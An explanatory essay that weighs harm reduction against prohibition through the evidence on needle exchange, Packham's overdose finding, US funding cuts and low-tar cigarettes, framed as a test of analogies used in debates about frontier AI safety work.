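# Harm reduction, prohibition and AI safety work: what the public-health disputes do and do not show

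## What are harm reduction and prohibition, and what divides them?

Harm reduction means trying to lower the damage that risky behaviour does without requiring anyone to stop. Prohibition makes an activity, or the supply of a product, illegal. Public-health workers, legislators and philosophers have argued over the two for decades, mostly in connection with drugs, tobacco, alcohol and teenage sex.

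Clean needles and low-tar cigarettes, both meant for people who would not stop injecting or smoking, show why the argument has lasted. LaBelle and Holtgrave, in *Harm Reduction and Its Role in Improving Health Outcomes*, trace modern harm reduction to the 1980s, when drug users and their allies began handing out sterile syringes so that people who went on injecting would not infect one another with HIV. *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health* (Kozlowski and Abrams, 2016) recounts that in 1967 most public-health officials thought less tar could mean less lung cancer, and the US government began testing cigarettes so that smokers could choose among them. Needle exchange has a good record against HIV, but smokers' risk stayed about the same with low-tar cigarettes, and many smokers came to believe it had fallen.

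People who work on AI safety have taken up both examples. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Some people who think nobody should build these models, because they see a serious chance of catastrophe, still do safety work, which is technical work meant to make AI systems less dangerous. It includes testing, security, safeguards against misuse, and alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Defenders compare these people to volunteers handing out clean needles, while critics compare them to scientists at a cigarette company. Some critics instead want an enforced halt to building more capable frontier AI. Judging either comparison requires knowing what happened with the needles and the cigarettes, and which features of each case decided the outcome.

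### Terms

*Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter in the Institute of Medicine's 2001 US report on tobacco, defines a policy as harm reduction if it openly assumes that the unwanted behaviour may continue and aims to lower the total of bad consequences, including those that come from continuing. A policy can meet this definition and still fail to reduce harm, and the Institute of Medicine warns that one usually cannot tell in advance, from theory, whether it will succeed. Many health officials who welcomed the low-tar cigarette saw it as harm reduction, but it did not reduce harm.

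Use reduction means lowering how much of an activity takes place, by persuasion, price, restriction or ban. *Setting goals for drug policy* credits the phrase to Robert MacCoun, a psychologist who studies drug policy, as a description of the American approach. The paper asks whether use reduction and harm reduction differ, since zero use would produce zero harm. They differ whenever use falls but not to zero, which is nearly always the case.

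Prohibition is one means of use reduction, and it can coexist with harm reduction. A city can hand out needles while heroin stays illegal. *Harm reduction and decriminalization in the United States* (1996), a critic's account, describes harm reduction as an attempt to keep the supply of drugs illegal while softening some of the harsh consequences. Abstinence-only teaching or treatment does exclude harm reduction, because it accepts complete avoidance as the sole goal and withholds advice on safer practice. Harm reduction can still include abstinence as a goal. In *Harm reduction*, an early statement of the approach, the addiction psychologist Marlatt (1996) treats abstinence as the ideal outcome and accepts lesser improvements as well.

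It also matters whom a rule binds. A law against possessing heroin exposes users to arrest, while a law against selling cigarettes binds companies and shops but not smokers. Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), an American campaign group that wants to end commercial cigarette sales, relies heavily on this difference when it rejects the word "prohibition" for its proposal. Under the proposal, police would not arrest anyone for carrying or smoking cigarettes, and people could still grow tobacco, give it away or bring it in from elsewhere. Tobacco companies prefer to blur this distinction. *Looking back and planning ahead*, a study of tobacco policy in New Zealand, quotes Japan Tobacco International's argument that a steep mandatory cut in the nicotine content of cigarettes amounted to prohibition. By the definition above, ASH's plan is a prohibition on supply, but that is very different from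 a ban on smoking, and evidence about one kind of rule does not automatically apply to the other.

### Harm per use and total harm

The most useful piece of theory in this literature is a multiplication. In *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), MacCoun separated three ways of dealing with a risky behaviour: getting fewer people to do it, getting those people to do it less, and making it less damaging when they do it. He later put the relation between them into a formula. Total harm, as MacCoun (2012), in *Moral Outrage and Opposition to Harm Reduction*, defines it, equals average harm times the number of users times the quantity each consumes, added up over the different types of harm. The last two factors together are simply the amount of use, so

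total harm = harm per use × amount of use.

Much confusion comes from mistaking a fall in harm per use for a fall in total harm. An engineer who makes each cigarette, injection or car journey safer has reduced only the harm per use. If the number of uses rises enough, total harm will still increase.

How much is enough? Suppose a measure cuts harm per use by a fraction *r*, and use then grows by a fraction *g*. The new total is the old total multiplied by (1 − *r*)(1 + *g*). It exceeds the old total when that product is greater than 1, and rearranging gives

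*g* > *r* / (1 − *r*).

With a 10% cut in harm per use, total harm rises once use grows by more than 11%. With a 30% cut, the threshold is 43%. With a 90% cut, use would have to reach ten times its old level before the gain disappeared. The tobacco researcher Lynn Kozlowski coined the term "risk/use equilibrium" for the line along which the two changes cancel out. He and his colleagues concluded from it that, in practice, products that reduce risk a lot are preferable to those that reduce it a little.

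The threshold rises slowly at first and then very steeply, which supports their advice. A modest rise in use can cancel a small reduction in risk. A small reduction is also harder to confirm, since a study needs far more people and more years to detect a 5% drop in risk than an 80% drop, and a product may be on sale for decades before anyone knows whether *r* was above zero. If it was zero, any growth in use only adds harm. When a fifth of adults already smoke, the number of smokers can grow at most fivefold, so new smokers alone could never cancel a reduction in risk of more than 80%.

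Small increases in use can combine to cancel a reduction in harm. If harm per use falls by 30%, total use has to rise by about 43% to offset it. A 20% rise in the number of users would not do that alone, but if each user also consumes 20% more, total use rises by 44%.

The same arithmetic applies to use reduction, though its supporters mention this less often. If a ban cuts use by half but makes each remaining use more than twice as dangerous, total harm goes up. MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, report an exercise in which MacCoun and two colleagues listed nearly 50 categories of drug-related harm and judged that the drug's illegality or the enforcement of the law was the main source of more than half of them. The exercise relied on three scholars' judgement rather than measurement, and a count of categories doesn't show how much harm each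 one involves. It does show why a fall in the number of users is, on its own, poor evidence that a ban is working.

Most drug users take little and a few take a great deal, so the harm falls mainly on heavy users and the people around them. MacCoun and Martin use this pattern to explain why cocaine-related harm in the United States stayed high while the number of users was dropping. A policy that gets occasional users to stop can look successful when measured by the number of users, yet barely reduce total harm.

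### How the gain can leak away

There are several routes by which use or risk can climb back after someone makes an activity safer, and they call for different evidence.

Compensation is a change in behaviour that cancels some or all of the gain from a safety measure. The standard example is the smoker who draws harder on a weaker cigarette. The data on safer cars are better. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American drivers had responded to safer vehicles by driving more dangerously, and that this more than offset the improvement. According to the Institute of Medicine, a substantial later literature refuted him. Drivers in safer cars do speed more, but deaths and injuries still fall. One study found that air bags cut total road deaths by between 13.8% and 26.1%. It also found that deaths inside cars fell while deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose, so some of the remaining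 harm shifted to people who had not chosen the risk and got no benefit from the air bags.

Compensation also depends on whether people notice the change. The Institute of Medicine quotes Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, who found that drivers did not measurably change their behavior when a safety measure was largely invisible to them, or when it affected only the severity of crashes and not their likelihood. A seller who advertises a safety improvement makes it visible, and so loses the protection against compensation that came from people not noticing it.

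The next route is through new users, since lower risk makes an activity more attractive to people who had stayed out because of the danger. Some advocates of safer nicotine products readily accept this. *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers*, a paper by one such advocate, treats the increase as simple economics and argues that a cure for lung cancer, which nobody would refuse, would bring in new smokers too. The paper was responding to a demand from a society of nicotine researchers that safer products must not increase the number of people using tobacco. The argument works against that demand, but growth in use is tolerable only up to the break-even point. The amount of growth varies. Studies of American schools that gave out condoms found little sign that more students had sex as a result, but several of them also found no increase in condom use. In Seattle,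 students took plenty of condoms from the school baskets and vending machines, possibly in place of ones they would have got elsewhere.

A less risky cigarette can also harm people who would otherwise have given up smoking. The Institute of Medicine distinguishes smokers who put off quitting because the danger seems smaller from former smokers who start again. For both groups, the new cigarette should be compared with not smoking. A cigarette with 30% less risk is safer than the old one but much more dangerous than none. This harm may not show up as growth in use. If the number of smokers would have fallen by a third but instead holds steady, a survey will show no change, so *g* should be measured against the lower number of smokers there would otherwise have been.

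Legitimation is the slowest of these routes and the hardest to measure, and it doesn't show up in laboratory measurements of harm per use. It means that an activity or industry becomes more acceptable and so meets less resistance from voters, regulators and parents as well as users. There is some evidence that this happens. Researchers writing in Scientific American surveyed more than 1,000 Americans and found that in some cases, when people objected to an activity because of the harm it caused, making it safer also made it more morally acceptable to them. That may be reasonable when the activity really is safer. It becomes a problem when people are reassured more than the improvement justifies, and an industry has every reason to let that happen. The California Tobacco Control Program's *Nicotine Maintenance and Its Role in Comprehensive Tobacco Control Programs* called harm reduction a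 serious threat to public-health efforts against tobacco, and noted that cigarette companies were already using the idea in their marketing. Legitimation can also work through the law, if a safer product removes the pressure for a rule that would have done more good.

### Whether helping condones

Some people would still oppose a needle programme even if everyone agreed that it lowered total harm. During his 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush rejected needle exchange and other "so-called" harm reduction, and Kleinig opens his discussion in *The Ethics of Harm Reduction* with that statement. The R Street Institute's *Messages Underpinning Backlash to U.S. Harm Reduction Policy* (2025) finds four main messages in the American opposition. Two are that the programmes damage communities and that they damage individuals, which can be tested against evidence. The other two are that the programmes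 "enable" drug use and that they send mixed messages about whether drug use is legal and right.

In 1998 MacCoun proposed three questions to distinguish between kinds of opponents. Would you still object to needle exchange if it reduced total harm? If so, would you object if it also caused no increase in drug use? And if so, would you object to drug use even if it were completely harmless? Someone who answers yes to all three has an objection that does not depend on *r* and *g*. To illustrate the last question, MacCoun and a colleague imagined a drug called Rhapsodol, which gives half an hour of pleasant visions and love for all living things, works only if the user keeps still, and has no aftereffects. MacCoun reports that even in Berkeley some listeners always want to ban it.

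MacCoun's surveys suggest that opposition of this kind is real but less common than the political debate would suggest. In 2004 he asked 1,050 Californian adults about one of four behaviours each. Of those asked about heroin, 85% favoured trying to stop people using it and 50% favoured clean needles. For skateboarding, the figures were 23% for stopping it and 86% for building parks with safety equipment. Support for one approach hardly predicted opposition to the other, so many people want both. A second survey found that respondents who called a behaviour immoral, disgusting, irresponsible or dangerous leaned towards stopping it over making it safer, and disgust was the strongest predictor. MacCoun takes this as a sign that moral outrage, rather than a calculation about risk, drives the preference. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support, because calling a behaviour "dangerous"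 may itself be a judgement about risk, and the model explained only about a third of the variation in people's answers.

A third study makes it harder to dismiss the reaction as conservative squeamishness. MacCoun gave each of 58 mostly liberal graduate students one of two proposals: clean needles for heroin users, or an Italian doctor's plan to replace female genital cutting with a symbolic pinprick under anaesthetic. The students preferred harm reduction for heroin and rejected it for cutting. The sample is tiny, but many readers will recognise the response in themselves. Opponents of the Italian plan gave a reason unrelated to squeamishness: a hospital that offers the milder version tacitly approves the practice, and so undercuts the women fighting to end it.

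Philosophers have tried to define when help amounts to complicity. Kirschenheiter and Corvino (2020) distinguish three ways to be complicit in a harm: enabling it by supplying a key ingredient, facilitating it by making it more likely, and condoning it by endorsing it. They argue that people who run supervised injection sites, where drug users inject while staff watch, do none of these, because the users could inject elsewhere, drug use does not go up, and one can offer a clean room without approving of what happens in it.

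Krieger (2026), in *An ethical defense of safer supply*, supports harm reduction but rejects the defence that the activity would have gone on anyway. Someone who sells a gun to a murderer is complicit, even if the murderer could have bought one next door or used a kitchen knife. By the same reasoning, when someone overdoses with a needle from an exchange, the exchange supplied a key ingredient and its staff bear some responsibility for the death. A programme might lower drug use across a whole city and still make that one death more likely. For Krieger, whether it is wrong to help therefore depends on whether the activity itself is wrong. Krieger thinks the medical drug use in question is not wrong, and concludes that the people who help have nothing to be ashamed of. The argument seems right about the gun. It also means that anyone who believes the activity is wrong cannot escape responsibility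 by saying it would have gone on without them, although they may still believe that the good they do outweighs their share in it.

The remaining question is what society owes people who will not stop using drugs. The severe answer is that people who choose drugs should live with the consequences, and that sparing them helps them do wrong. Travis Rieder, a bioethicist who favours harm reduction, sets out this view fairly in Cato Unbound's *There's a lot of agreement around harm reduction* (2019), calling it catastrophically mistaken but understandable given certain beliefs about responsibility. Porter (2020), in *Harm Reduction and Moral Desert in the Context of Drug Policy*, accepts for the sake of argument that people should get what they deserve, but replies that drug use, even if wrong, is not wrong enough to deserve HIV or death by overdose.

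King (2020), in *Harm Reduction*, goes further and denies that the programmes were ever based on adding up harms. Speed limits and food rules lower harm too, and hardly anyone calls them harm reduction. The programmes that carry the name are distinctive because they serve people whom others despise or neglect, and King thinks a strict comparison of costs and benefits would often favour spending the money elsewhere. On this account, a volunteer who hands out needles is acting on a duty to the worst-off. Unusually for a sympathetic writer, King also counts the mixed message as a real, if diffuse, harm and complains that advocates leave it out of their calculations because they have already decided that drug use is not wrong.

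If King is right, the moral case for providing clean needles depends heavily on who receives them. An addict at risk of infection has a claim on other people's help that a manufacturer does not. Weinstock (2020), in *Disagreement, Unenforceability, and Harm Reduction*, separates two further grounds for harm reduction, which also apply in different cases. One is that the authorities cannot enforce a ban, so they may as well limit the damage. The other is that reasonable people disagree about whether the activity is wrong, so the state should not act as though the question were settled. The first ground does not apply where a ban would work.

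## Did needle exchange save lives?

Heroin had been banned for decades when needle exchange began, and people were injecting it anyway. The programmes very probably slowed the spread of HIV among those people, and so saved lives. It is much less clear whether they also changed the number of overdose deaths. That question has become urgent in the United States since about 2013, when fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, began to spread through the drug supply.

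### How a shared syringe spreads infection

When someone injects a drug into a vein, a little blood enters the syringe and some stays there. The next person to use the syringe injects that blood along with the drug. If the first person has HIV or hepatitis C, a virus that attacks the liver, the second can be infected. A sterile syringe contains no blood, so it prevents transmission by this route.

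A needle exchange can slow an epidemic without providing a clean syringe for every injection. A contaminated syringe can infect people only while it is being shared, so removing it sooner makes infection less likely. Allen, Park and colleagues, in the *Oral abstracts of the 21st International AIDS Conference*, describe the core goal of exchanges as shortening the time contaminated syringes circulate and supplying more new syringes. These aims can conflict, because a strict rule of one new syringe for each used one brings back more used syringes but limits how many clean ones a person can have. Baltimore dropped the rule in 2014 and let people take what they needed.

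Edward Kaplan, an operations researcher at Yale, and his colleagues tested this reasoning in New Haven, Connecticut. They marked each syringe with a code, recorded when it went out and came back, and tested the residue in returned syringes for HIV. The share of returned syringes that tested positive fell as the programme went on. Kaplan then used a mathematical model to estimate how many infections the programme had prevented.

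Unlike most early research, the study did not rely on drug users' own accounts of whether they shared needles. But it measured contaminated needles, and used the model to estimate how many infections were prevented. The programme did at least reach the right people, since the New Haven van had 700 clients in its first seven months and 60% of them had HIV, according to *Scoping out the literature on mobile needle and syringe programs*.

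### Origins and drug-equipment laws

Doctors identified the first AIDS cases among people who injected drugs in 1981, but the problem looked small until a test for HIV became available. *30 Years on Selected Issues in the Prevention of HIV* reports that testing then found the virus in more than half of injectors in New York City and Edinburgh and a third of those in Amsterdam. The Netherlands, which had started the first syringe exchange in 1984, then expanded it quickly. The United Kingdom ran and evaluated a pilot before setting up a national programme, and Australia also acted quickly.

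The United States banned federal funding for clean-needle programmes in 1988, as Vital City's *Reduce Harm, Save Lives* notes. Many states also had laws against drug paraphernalia, meaning equipment for taking drugs, and police could use them to arrest a volunteer for carrying sterile syringes. Needle exchange was still illegal in 15 states in 2017. Texas has a single legal programme, in San Antonio, because the state made an exception for one county. Other groups there hand out needles illegally, according to the San Antonio Report, a local news site.

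Scott County, Indiana, became the best-known example of what can happen without an exchange. According to *Harm reduction in the USA*, the county of 23,744 people had 181 new HIV infections in 2015, or about one for every 130 residents. Exchange was illegal in Indiana when the outbreak began. The state later legalised it, and the federal government relaxed its funding ban to let grants pay for staff, though still not for needles. This one outbreak shows how fast HIV can spread through a small group of people who share equipment, but not how many infections an exchange would have prevented.

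### The evidence on HIV

Fernandes, Cary and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs*, brought together 13 systematic reviews covering 133 separate studies from 1989 to 2012. They concluded that needle exchange reduced HIV transmission and risky injecting, but found mixed results for hepatitis C. Programmes did better when they reached a large share of injectors and offered other services too. However, the reviews rated most of the underlying studies as poor, and Fernandes and colleagues judged only two of the 13 reviews to be at low risk of bias.

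Randomised trials would give stronger evidence, but there are hardly any. Davis, Daily and colleagues (2017) explain in *Needle exchange programs for the prevention of hepatitis C virus infection* that researchers consider it unethical to deny people clean needles for the sake of a trial. Most studies instead compare people who use an exchange with people who don't, or a city before and after an exchange opened. The first comparison may well understate the benefit, because people who inject most often have the most reason to visit an exchange and are already at greater risk.

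In a larger overview, *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission*, Tonin, Alves da Costa and Fernandez-Llimos (2024) covered 33 systematic reviews, 14 of them about needle exchange. They estimated that needle exchange reduces the risk of HIV or hepatitis C infection by 10–40%, and that opioid agonist treatment, which replaces street opioids with a prescribed one such as methadone, reduces it by 50–60%. The difference makes sense because clean needles make each injection safer, while methadone removes many of the injections. The two seem to work best together, although most of the reviews behind these figures were of low or critically low quality.

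In one review in that collection, Aspinall and colleagues pooled 12 studies with about 12,000 participants. They found 34% less HIV transmission with needle exchange, with a margin of error from a 57% reduction to a 1% increase. In the better studies alone, the reduction was 58%, with a range of 19% to 78%. This larger estimate is reassuring because weak studies often exaggerate a treatment's benefits.

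There are exceptions. *High coverage needle/syringe programs for people who inject drugs* looked at programmes in poorer countries that reached more than half of local injectors. The proportion of injectors with HIV fell in four studies, by 3 to 15 percentage points, and rose in two, by 6 and 16 points. The most recent American evidence fits the general pattern. *Exploring Sexually Transmitted and Bloodborne Infection Rates in Florida* (Elkamel, Meaders and colleagues, 2026) found that HIV rates fell after Florida's programmes opened, while hepatitis C rates stayed level.

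### Why hepatitis C is harder to stop

Hepatitis C spreads more easily than HIV through shared needles, and far more injectors already have it. *HIV control programs reduce HIV incidence but not HCV incidence*, a study from Hai Phong in Vietnam, cites an estimate that a syringe contaminated with hepatitis C is 5 to 20 times as infectious as one contaminated with HIV. Fernandes and colleagues quote worldwide figures of some 13 to 16 million injectors, of whom about 10 million have hepatitis C and 1.2 million have HIV, so a borrowed syringe is much more likely to contain hepatitis C than HIV.

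A little arithmetic shows why this matters so much. If each use of a contaminated syringe infects a person with probability *p*, the chance of infection after *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In an invented example, *p* is 0.5% for HIV and 5% for hepatitis C, and an exchange halves a person's exposures from 100 a year to 50. The yearly risk of HIV falls from 39% to 22%, but the risk of hepatitis C falls only from 99% to 92%, because 50 exposures still make infection very likely. A programme would have to eliminate almost all sharing to reduce the hepatitis C risk substantially.

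Even that might not be enough, since people also share filters, rinse water and the cookers in which they dissolve the drug. *The provision of non-needle/syringe drug injecting paraphernalia* describes a study of two Californian neighbourhoods where an illegal exchange gave out kits with filters and alcohol wipes. The proportion of people who shared such items fell from 62% to 40% over three years. But people who had used the exchange were not significantly less likely to share them than people who had not, so something else may have caused the fall.

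The direct evidence on hepatitis C is mixed. Davis and colleagues found only six usable studies, with 2,437 participants. One group of studies showed no consistent association between exchange use and infection. The other showed exchange users catching the virus at twice the rate of non-users, perhaps because heavier injectors are more likely to use exchanges. The Vietnamese study cites another analysis in which needle programmes were associated with 76% less hepatitis C infection in Europe but no clear reduction in North America.

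### Packham's finding on overdose deaths

The most serious challenge to needle exchange comes from an economics paper, *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham, 2022). It found that after exchanges opened in American counties, HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18.2%, but deaths from opioids rose by about a fifth.

No official list of exchanges existed, so Packham built one from directories, maps and calls to the programmes. It contained 86 openings in 79 counties between 2009 and 2016. She then used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose opioid deaths rise by 6 per 100,000 people in counties that open an exchange and by 4 in counties that don't. The method attributes the extra 2 to the exchange. In simplified form, her model was

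rate in a county in a given year = county effect + year effect + other factors + θ × (1 if an exchange has opened, otherwise 0).

The county effect accounts for anything permanent about a place, such as long-standing poverty, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect the whole country. Packham's preferred version also accounts for year-to-year changes specific to each state. After these adjustments, θ is the estimated effect of opening an exchange. It is causal only if the two groups of counties would have followed parallel trends without the exchanges, and Packham found no sign that they were diverging before the programmes opened.

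| Counties that opened an exchange | HIV diagnoses per 100,000 | Opioid deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All 79 | −0.96 (−15%) | +2.12 (+22%) |
| 46 urban | −1.15 | +1.40 (not significant) |
| 33 rural | −0.31 (not significant) | +2.51 (significant only at the 10% level) |

Packham estimates that opening an exchange led to about one fewer HIV diagnosis and three more opioid deaths per county each year. If both effects are real, the exchanges in these counties increased total harm, because the added deaths outweigh the infections prevented. But her national total of over 6,000 extra drug deaths does not follow from her results. Four more drug deaths per county each year, across 79 counties, would total about 2,500 over eight years even if every exchange had opened on the first day.

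The increase in deaths was concentrated in counties whose programmes opened in 2013 or later, after fentanyl arrived. It also appeared larger in rural areas, where treatment is scarce, but the rural and urban estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference.

Packham suggests that free equipment lowers the cost of injecting, and that an exchange introduces users to one another and to new suppliers. Some of her other data fit this explanation. Arrests for possessing opioids rose by 13–28% after exchanges opened, and opioid-related emergency visits also rose. She acknowledges that some of the extra visits could be by people who would have died if an exchange had not given them naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, or taught them to call for help. At one rural exchange, in Portsmouth, Ohio, only 1% of clients accepted a referral to treatment.

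She also re-ran the analysis in 105 ways, changing the sample, the comparison counties and the form of the model. Every estimate for opioid deaths showed a rise, and 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level. The HIV estimates were less consistent, with 95 showing a fall but only 24 significant even at the looser 10% level. Accepting her HIV result while dismissing her overdose result would therefore be inconsistent without a reason that applies only to overdoses.

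### What the critics answered

The Economist covered Packham's study under a headline suggesting that exchanges might be killing drug users. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, replied for the Global Commission on Drug Policy, which she chairs, in *Needle and syringe programmes save lives* (2023). She called the study an outlier against decades of research. Her main objection was survivor bias, because exchanges open and stay open in places where injecting is increasing, and those places would have had more overdoses anyway. McKenna, reviewing the paper for the R Street Institute, added that Packham's data left out programmes that had opened and then closed. If exchanges closed where the need had passed, the remaining ones would be in the worst-hit counties.

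Packham's paper already contained a partial answer. She found only two closures before the end of her study period, too few to produce the result, although her records could have missed others. The county effect in her model also adjusts for places that had always had more injecting, but not for places where injecting was about to get worse.

McKenna also objected that the study treated all exchanges alike, whether or not they supplied naloxone. Packham had noted that 82% of programmes gave out more syringes than they took in, so most did not impose a one-for-one rule, but this does not answer McKenna's point about naloxone. Packham reported that just over half of programmes provided it. By 2021, according to *State and Local Syringe Distribution Laws*, more than 90% of American exchanges provided naloxone, more than 80% gave out strips for detecting fentanyl, and more than 30% offered medication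 for opioid addiction on site. Because services have changed, Packham's estimate may not apply to exchanges now, even if it was right for 2009–2016.

McKenna's best point is that the timing of fentanyl's arrival could explain the rise in deaths. Fentanyl sometimes reached even neighbouring counties in different years. If local health workers saw it coming and opened an exchange in response, deaths would jump just after the opening, as they did in the first year, even if the exchange caused none of them. Parallel trends before the opening cannot rule this out, and adjusting for each state's yearly changes removes only the part of fentanyl's arrival that was common to a whole state. Packham's comparison with bordering counties partly addresses the problem, and it still showed an increase in deaths. But fentanyl would raise overdose deaths without doing much to HIV diagnoses, so her HIV result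 could be right and her result on deaths wrong.

No published study appears to have replicated the overdose finding with later data. The Florida study examined infections, not overdose deaths. *Drug policies and annual opioid overdose mortality in U.S. states* compared ten states from 2018 to 2023, chosen for having the best and worst trends in opioid overdose deaths. States with stronger harm-reduction policies tended to have better trends, but the correlation was not statistically significant, and states with tougher enforcement also did better. A comparison of ten states selected this way cannot confirm or refute the overdose finding.

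### The American funding dispute since 2025

In July 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against federal support for harm reduction. Under the order, as quoted in the Massachusetts newspaper Athol Daily News (2025), grants from the federal addiction agency should not fund "programs that fail to achieve adequate outcomes", and the order classed harm reduction among these. The San Antonio exchange stood to lose about $1 million of its $3.7 million budget.

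The order did not make exchanges illegal. CHLPI (2025), a health-law centre at Harvard, explains that exchanges operate mostly under state exemptions from paraphernalia laws, which the order left in place. R Street's *Why States Should Think Twice Before Banning SSPs* reports that Idaho repealed its own authorisation of exchanges in 2024 and that West Virginia legislators have proposed doing the same.

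Officials have since extended the restrictions to drug testing, barring grants from paying for strips that let people check street drugs for dangerous additives, as Maucione (2026) reported in August in *Federal funds can't be used to give test strips to drug users*. The administration argues that such testing promotes drug use, according to Sisk (2026) in *‘A Hard Time’ as Federal Cuts Hobble Efforts To Stop Overdoses*. Congress has not cut the addiction agency's overall budget, which rose by $65 million for 2026, according to an interviewee in Filter's *“Survival Mode” Amid Trump’s Health Care and Harm Reduction Cuts*.

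In June 2026 Kirk Fetters and colleagues at the University of Colorado published a simulation of the cuts in JAMA Network Open. It covered five years and the roughly 3.7 million Americans who inject drugs. Nobody knows exactly how much of the exchanges' money is federal, so the researchers tried a low figure of 11% and a high one of 80%. They estimated 1,100 extra deaths in the mildest scenario, in which funding was restored after a year, and 39,600 in the worst, in which the exchanges lost 80% of their funding for all five years.

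Reports differ on how many of those 39,600 deaths were overdoses. The university's announcement, *New Study Projects Thousands of Preventable Deaths* (Pieters, 2026), gives 15,600. Psychiatric News Alert's *Federal Funding Cuts to Syringe Service Programs May Result in 40,000 Deaths* (2026) gives 16,000 in one place and 5,600 in another. The 5,600 is almost certainly a misprint, because the university reports a 6.9% increase over the 226,900 overdose deaths the model projected without cuts, which is about 15,700.

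These deaths are projected, not observed. A model of this kind predicts more overdoses after a cut only if its inputs imply that exchanges prevent overdoses. Packham disputes that assumption, so the projection is not evidence against her. Its overdose figures depend on the effect that researchers know least about, and it leaves out HIV and hepatitis C infections, even though preventing them is the benefit with the best evidence.

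### Why it worked against HIV

Needle exchange prevents HIV in an unusually direct way, by replacing syringes that may contain infected blood with sterile ones. Researchers already knew that shared syringes spread HIV when they designed the programmes. The proposed effects on overdoses are less direct. They depend on prices, friendships and the local drug market, and researchers still disagree about whether exchanges raise or lower the number of deaths.

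The result was also easy to check. A blood test shows whether someone has HIV, so health officials could count infections instead of relying on what clients said or how well run the service seemed. A city could learn within a few years whether its epidemic was slowing.

Needle suppliers had little reason to hide a failure. LaBelle and Holtgrave, writing for Brookings (2024), note that front-line workers usually work for little or no pay, and that in parts of Michigan both they and their clients still risk arrest over the equipment. An exchange that depends on grants has some interest in keeping its client numbers up, but it sells no drugs and earns nothing when a client injects more often.

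## What did filtered and low-tar cigarettes do to smokers' risk?

Smokers who switched from unfiltered cigarettes to ordinary filtered ones probably lowered their risk of lung cancer somewhat. Those who chose low-tar brands seem to have had no lower risk than smokers of ordinary filtered cigarettes, even when the official tar figure was less than half as high.

Health officials took decades to learn how filtered and low-tar cigarettes affected smokers' risk. Needle programmes could check for HIV with a blood test, but lung cancer usually appears many years after someone starts smoking. In the meantime, officials relied on a proxy measure, an easily tested quantity that stands in for the harm people care about. They used the amount of tar that a machine collected when it smoked the cigarette.

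### Filters, holes and the smoking machine

Tar is the particulate matter in cigarette smoke and contains many of the chemicals that cause cancer. American manufacturers began selling filtered cigarettes in large numbers in the 1950s, after researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer. Filtered brands grew from 1.4% of US sales in 1952 to over 40% by the end of the decade, according to *Illusion of filtration* (Cummings, Roberson and colleagues, 2023).

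The standard filter is a plug of cellulose acetate fibres that traps some of the particles in smoke. From the late 1960s manufacturers also made rings of tiny holes in the paper around the filter, a little over a centimetre from the mouth end. Air enters through the holes during each puff and dilutes the smoke. *Cigarette Design*, by Kozlowski, O'Connor and Sweeney, calls this ventilation the major innovation behind the modern low-tar cigarette. It is a chapter of the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001), usually known as Monograph 13. Among 32 American brands, air from the holes made up from 0 to 83% of a puff.

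The official tar figures came from a test that the US Federal Trade Commission adopted in 1967. The machine leaves any ventilation holes in the filter uncovered and takes a two-second, 35 ml puff once a minute until the cigarette burns down to a set length. Tobacco-industry researchers had picked these settings arbitrarily in the 1930s to compare cigarettes, nearly all of which were then unfiltered.

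People smoke harder than the machines used to measure tar. Across 32 studies, the average puff was 43 ml and the average gap between puffs was 34 seconds, so a typical smoker drew about twice as much smoke per minute as the machine. Manufacturers could also lower a cigarette's tar reading without changing the smoke itself. If a cigarette burns faster, the machine takes fewer puffs, and if the paper overwrap is longer, the machine stops earlier, leaving tobacco that a person can still smoke. The average American cigarette measured 12.0 mg of tar by 1997, down from 21.6 mg in 1968.

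A smoker can undo the dilution by taking a bigger puff. If air from the holes makes up a fraction *d* of each puff, the puff has to grow by

*d* / (1 − *d*)

to contain as much smoke as before. This is the break-even formula for total harm again, with dilution in place of the cut in harm per use. Kozlowski and his colleagues worked out what it means for four brands:

| Brand | Air from the holes | Puff needed to match an undiluted 35 ml puff |
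|---|---|---|
| Marlboro (regular) | 13% | 40 ml |
| Marlboro Light | 23% | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Light 100 | 40% | 58 ml |
| Carlton 100 | 83% | 206 ml |

The puff for a Marlboro Light is barely larger than the average puff in the 32 studies. Ventilation also makes larger puffs easier to take, because the holes reduce the suction needed and the added air makes the smoke less harsh. Nobody could comfortably take a 206 ml puff, but a Carlton smoker can take more puffs instead. Two Philip Morris studies each recorded a smoker who drew nearly 1,400 ml of smoke from one Carlton, almost five times what the machine drew.

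Some smokers of light cigarettes cover the filter holes with their lips or fingers, usually without knowing that the holes exist. Many accounts emphasise this, but it matters mainly for the brands whose smoke is most diluted. In one experiment, covering the holes raised smokers' intake of carbon monoxide, a marker of how much smoke they inhale, by 239% with Carlton. It made no measurable difference with Marlboro Lights, where a slightly bigger puff is enough to make up for the dilution.

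### Why the tar came back with the nicotine

Most regular smokers depend on nicotine and adjust how they smoke until they get their usual dose. Low-tar cigarettes contained enough nicotine for them to do this. The brands with the lowest ratings yielded 0.1 mg of nicotine in machine tests, but their tobacco contained between 8.7 and 11.2 mg, about as much as the average American cigarette.

Nicotine and tar come out in the same smoke, so a smoker who makes up for lost nicotine also takes in most of the lost tar. The average cigarette produced 16.0 mg of tar per milligram of nicotine in 1968 and 13.5 mg in 1997. A smoker whose nicotine intake stayed the same would have cut their tar intake by about 16%, while the official tar figure fell by 44%.

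Even the 16% is probably too generous, because the ratio of tar to nicotine rises when people smoke harder. When R. J. Reynolds, a large American manufacturer, tested its low-tar brand Now with 50 ml puffs every 30 seconds, the ratio rose from 8.3 to 11.0.

Monograph 13 concludes that smokers who chose to switch brands appeared to compensate completely for the lost nicotine. Laboratory studies that switched people abruptly found less compensation, plausibly because smokers need time to learn how to smoke a new cigarette.

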